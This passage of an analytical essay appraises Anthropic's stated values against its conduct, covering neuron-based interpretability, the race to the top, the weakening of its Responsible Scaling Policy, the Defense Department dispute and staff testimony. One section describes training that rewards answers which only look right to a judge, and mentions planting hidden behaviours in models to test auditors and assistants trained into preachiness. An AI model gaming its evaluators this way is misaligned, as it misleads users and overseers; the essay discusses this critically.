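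The simpler method did less well on some practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A team with plenty of labelled examples would therefore still have reason to train a classifier. The selected neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour.

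Shone and Dunlap presented the work as a response to three technical objections, not as an application of a company value. Researchers outside Anthropic also reached similar conclusions. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explaining a model with neurons took no more parts than explaining it with sparse autoencoders. In October, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers could study networks directly instead of untangling them first. The value therefore probably isn't needed to explain the return to neurons.

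This history also shows a weakness in the procedure. Researchers tried the simple method, decided it had failed and added complexity, just as the procedure recommends. If Cammarata is right, they misread the evidence, partly because their tools were weak and partly because the design of an early image model made its last layers unusually hard to understand. The field then worked for years on more elaborate methods.

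The simple method could still fail on larger models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), by Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others, described neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter at any moment. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) pointed out that these sparsity figures came from one model, and tested 23. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the largest model needed 21.5% of its neurons for each token (a word or part of a word), compared with 37.9% for the smallest, but it needed about 20 times as many neurons in total. So even if each neuron is easy to understand, the whole explanation might become too long for anyone to read.

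testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raised a different problem. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations unlike the training data, so a method that works on ordinary text may not be tested where it matters most.

### When a simple method only seems to work

Most of these examples come from people explaining a success. Cherny was unusually open about failure, saying that about half his ideas are bad and that roughly 80 of 100 versions of Claude Code's loading animation never shipped. But those figures don't cover cases where a team stayed with a simple method for too long. A fair test of the heuristic would need a list of projects chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have published one.

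A more serious problem arises when models' work becomes harder to judge. Most people can see what is wrong with instructions for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, but a subtle error in a long scientific analysis could take an expert days to find, and a feedback model might miss it too. Training would reward answers that look right to the judge, even when they are wrong. The scores would keep improving, so nobody following the procedure would see a reason to add anything to it.

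Bai and colleagues recognised part of this danger in 2022. They wrote that AI supervision might work for very capable systems if the supervisor became proportionally more capable and stayed aligned with human goals. They also warned that needing less human feedback makes it easier to release systems that people haven't thoroughly tested and observed. Their method is simple partly because it removes people from a step where they might have noticed something odd.

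The best argument for simple methods is that they expose problems early. A team can build one quickly, see how it fails and change it before much depends on it. Bai and colleagues found that assistants trained for too long became preachy, telling people they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in response to all sorts of hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles used in training seemed to help. A person can read all 16 principles and guess which one caused the problem, which isn't possible with tens of thousands of labels.

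This reply is convincing for faults that people notice and can tolerate once. When Claude Code's users complained about the hidden file details, the team changed them. But users might not complain about a model that gave subtly wrong answers, and a single failure in a safeguard against cyberattacks could do great harm. In such cases, a team can keep the method simple but should put much more effort into measurement. For example, it can plant a fault in a model and see whether people who don't know about it can find it. In their second paper, Shone and Dunlap reported that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training. A method that fails this kind of test needs more work, however well it scores elsewhere. Passing is weaker evidence, because faults that arise by accident may be harder to find than planted ones.

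## Whether the company's conduct matches its values

Outsiders can check two of the seven values against events. If Anthropic ignites a race to the top on safety, rivals should adopt its safety practices because those practices win it customers or staff. The claim would look weak if rivals adopted them for other reasons, or copied Anthropic's products much faster than its safeguards. If Anthropic puts the mission first, its leaders should sometimes choose an option they expect to lose the company money or influence. Dropping a commitment once it became inconvenient would be evidence that they don't put the mission first.

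### The race to the top

The race works only if Anthropic introduces a safety practice, customers or job candidates prefer the company because of it, and rivals notice what they are losing and adopt the practice too.

Daniela Amodei gave Sixth Street two examples. She said that business customers chose Claude because of its guardrails, and that competitors found they had to offer similar ones. She also said that people who came to Anthropic to work on interpretability had been interviewing at its competitors too, and had told them they would be keener to join a company with an interpretability team. Competitors then started setting up such teams.

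Both examples contain every step of the chain, so they are more useful than a general claim of influence. But Amodei named no customers or competitors, and other explanations are possible. In the same interview she said Claude had arguably been the strongest model for most of the past several years, so businesses may have chosen it for its abilities and seen the guardrails as a bonus. Rivals may have started interpretability teams because the research looked promising. Better evidence would be a customer who turned down a more capable model because it lacked guardrails.

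Amodei looks for practices that are both good in themselves and good for business, which limits what the race to the top can achieve. A bank will pay for a filter that stops its chatbot from embarrassing it. But a safeguard against a rare catastrophe may slow the product down without giving any single customer a reason to prefer it, so rivals could leave it out without losing sales.

Anthropic's other main example is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) claimed that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies later built filters against bioweapons misuse that resemble its own. It also said that such policies informed laws in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

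In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach (2026) objected that the companies may have developed their frameworks in parallel under similar regulatory pressure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gives this some support. The company wrote that it had designed the policy in the spirit of a framework from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and of government proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States. It added that the policy helped it meet voluntary commitments to the White House. Several leading companies had made those commitments, which the White House announced in July 2023, two months before the first version of Anthropic's policy.

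Both explanations could be partly right. A government can ask for a risk policy without knowing what it should contain, and companies that need one quickly tend to borrow from an existing one. Anthropic may therefore have influenced the content of its rivals' frameworks more than their decision to write them. That would still be useful, but it wouldn't show that competition pushed them to adopt frameworks, since Anthropic offers no evidence that either rival was losing customers or staff for lack of one.

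Critics also say that Anthropic speeds up the race to build more capable models. The pressure that makes a rival copy a guardrail will also make it copy a better coding tool. Dubach proposed comparing how quickly safety practices and capabilities spread between companies, and thought the evidence up to May 2026 suggested that capabilities spread faster. He didn't measure either speed, so this is more an informed impression than a result.

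Some early supporters had expected Anthropic to avoid this problem by never releasing a model that was ahead of its competitors' models. After talking with Dario Amodei, at least two investors reportedly believed he had committed to this. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and described it as ahead of its peers. Some employees have replied that holding back was the company's strategy for a time but never a promise. One outside researcher thought that Anthropic was probably right to push ahead, but that its leaders had been either dishonest or careless in predicting what they would do.

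Much of this disagreement is about what would have happened without Anthropic. If rivals would have built equally capable models almost as soon, Anthropic's products add little danger and its safety work is mostly a gain. But if its success makes rivals invest more and release models sooner, the benefit of the practices it spreads has to outweigh the harm of having less time to prepare for those models.

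### Decisions with a visible cost

The clearest example of a decision that harmed the company was over military use. Anthropic's terms banned the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Dubach, the US Department of Defense tried to renegotiate these restrictions, Anthropic refused, and the department designated the company a "supply-chain risk". On 26 March 2026 a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, finding that the government had punished it for bringing public scrutiny to the dispute.

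Two courts have since reached different conclusions. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation, but on 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

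The refusal may not have cost Anthropic revenue overall. The journalist Manthorpe wrote in *Notes on Anthropic* that people often ask whether they should try Claude and whether Anthropic is "the ethical AI company". A public fight over surveillance would help that reputation. But Anthropic's leaders were defying one of the most powerful customers in the world, and they couldn't have known how customers or judges would react. The refusal could still have been a real sacrifice when they made it, even if it turned out well for them.

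Dubach gave an earlier example from November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman and offered Dario Amodei the job of chief executive or a merger with Anthropic. Amodei declined both. Dubach described this as the greatest sacrifice Amodei could have made to show his credibility. His refusal is weaker evidence than the military dispute, because someone who cared only about success might also have preferred running his own growing company to taking over one in turmoil.

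In the most recent case, Dario Amodei announced on 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues.

The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, probably in part because researchers can keep making progress in the meantime. The estimate is a good reason not to treat the delay as a large gain in safety, though it doesn't cover whatever Anthropic achieves with the time.

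The delay is stronger evidence of the company's priorities than those few days suggest. Six weeks is a long time for a company whose rivals are still training models, and no rule seems to have forced Anthropic to wait. The delay will also test the race to the top. If OpenAI or Google announces a similar pause and attributes it to pressure from its own staff or to Anthropic's example, that would be better evidence for the race to the top than anything in the history of the RSP.

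### The loosening of the RSP

Anthropic made the November delay at its own discretion. Until February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy could have required a delay. In the 2025 version, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that commitment.

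| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If the required safeguards aren't ready | Use equally strong temporary measures or withdraw the model; pause training of equal or stronger models until security is adequate | Delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| Safeguards for future models | Requirements tied to thresholds of capability, with the higher levels mostly undefined | Some company plans, public goals that aren't binding, and recommendations for the whole industry |
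| Public reporting | Key material about testing and release | A Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Both promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay for as long as it keeps a significant lead. It will also delay if all competitors with such models can show that they have catastrophic risk under control and Anthropic can't yet match them.

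If instead three companies are equally advanced and one of them is careless, neither promise applies, although this may be the most dangerous situation. Anthropic would still have to publish its assessment of the risks. If its case for going ahead relied heavily on the risks that rivals were creating anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, would have to approve the assessment.

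Anthropic said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. It added that one company might not be able to build the strictest safeguards alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

Its central argument was that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the founder who proposed Constitutional AI, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

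This is a serious argument, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the original promise in 2023, and it concedes that the situation it fears hasn't happened yet. If rivals copy the new policy, as Anthropic says they copied the old one, careful companies would hold each other to a high standard, but a single careless competitor at the same level would release all of them from their promises to delay.

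Whether Anthropic broke its word depends partly on what it had led people to expect. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defended the change in a personal capacity. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that, in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had called the RSP an explicit commitment and said people should hold the company to it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the promises Anthropic had abandoned included the one not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

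Supporters can argue that putting the mission first requires dropping a harmful rule, and they may be right. But if staying among the leading developers serves the mission, Anthropic can defend almost any commercially convenient decision in the same way. The old RSP was valuable because Anthropic had said in advance what would make it stop. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, but any company is free to do so.

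Critics list other commitments that they say Anthropic broke or quietly weakened:

- The 2023 RSP included a promise to manage the company's finances so that it could afford a pause. Critics say Anthropic later removed this without announcing it.
- In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. Anthropic's own log confirms that it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders, where it had previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state.
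- Critics accuse Anthropic of trying to weaken or kill SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, while claiming to favour regulation. An employee replied that the company wanted a weaker bill with a better chance of becoming law. The governor vetoed it anyway.

One commenter replied that the list mixed evidence with inference and made too little allowance for leaders who had honestly changed their minds. An Anthropic employee accepted some of the facts but rejected much of the framing, and said he had private information to the contrary, which readers can't check. The change to the insider rule is easier to assess because Anthropic disclosed it openly. However, the change relaxed a standard just as it was about to become binding.

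More of the disagreement probably comes from how likely people think an AI catastrophe is, which further evidence about Anthropic's honesty won't settle. People who think a catastrophe is fairly unlikely can see a company that makes sensible compromises and behaves better than its rivals, while those who think it is likely find the same compromises unacceptable because they think nobody should be building these models yet.

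### How people read the culture

Outsiders often describe Anthropic's staff as believers. The Information, a technology news site, reported that some researchers, whom it didn't name, call Anthropic's employees "cultish". It suggested that Dario Amodei's regular talks to staff and the weight given to the behavioural interview might be partly why. Other people in the industry evidently notice an unusual degree of devotion, but the label doesn't show whether employees can disagree with their leaders.

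Manthorpe thought that Anthropic's definite beliefs about risk, geopolitics, jobs and the state distinguish it more than its values do. For example, while President Trump was visiting China, Anthropic published a paper arguing that the United States should stop China from competing with it in AI. The seven values mention none of these subjects, so two people could agree on every value and still disagree about China. The list therefore leaves out much of what guides the company.

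Manthorpe also described a small failure to "hold light and shade". After an interview about AI misleading people, an Anthropic researcher mentioned a former professor's view that AI would greatly improve advice. Manthorpe said the researcher should have brought this up in the interview, and the researcher replied, "That's not the Anthropic way." Manthorpe concluded that the company's people sometimes seem afraid of sounding too positive. Mowshowitz made the opposite complaint about the company's filing for investors.

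Some people join Anthropic despite doubts about the company. One philosopher announced in late 2025 that he was leaving a grant-making foundation to help design Claude's character. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future, and that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He joined because he expected to do useful work there and thought the world was probably better off with Anthropic than without it, though he wasn't sure. He also said he felt better about its attitude to safety than about some competitors'.

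The researcher Jacob Coxon left in 2026 over similar fears. He told Axios that he had resigned after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. In his departure post, he wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but worried that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also thought that excessive fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead.

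Coxon's sincerity is hard to doubt because he gave up his Anthropic shares, a far stronger test than asking candidates how they would feel if the stock went to zero. He still has a financial interest in the industry through his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. His resignation is better evidence about the pressures on AI companies than about misconduct at Anthropic.

None of this testimony comes from a representative sample. Current employees have passed an interview about their values, many own shares, and people who disliked the company may already have left. Those who resign and speak publicly are unusually critical. The head of Anthropic's safeguards research also resigned in 2026, but two departures can't show how many of the more than 2,000 colleagues who stayed shared their views.

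Until 2024, Anthropic also had some departing employees sign agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. It stopped enforcing them after public criticism, and in the 2026 RSP it promised not to use such terms to stop people from raising safety concerns. Silence from people who left before then is therefore weak evidence that they were content.

Testimony is most useful when you wouldn't expect it from someone in the speaker's position. The philosopher joined Anthropic while saying it could play an important part in a catastrophe, and Coxon left in alarm while saying he had seen no compromise on safety. Coxon's statement deserves more weight than the same words from an executive, but after four months as a researcher he may not have known about decisions made elsewhere in the company.
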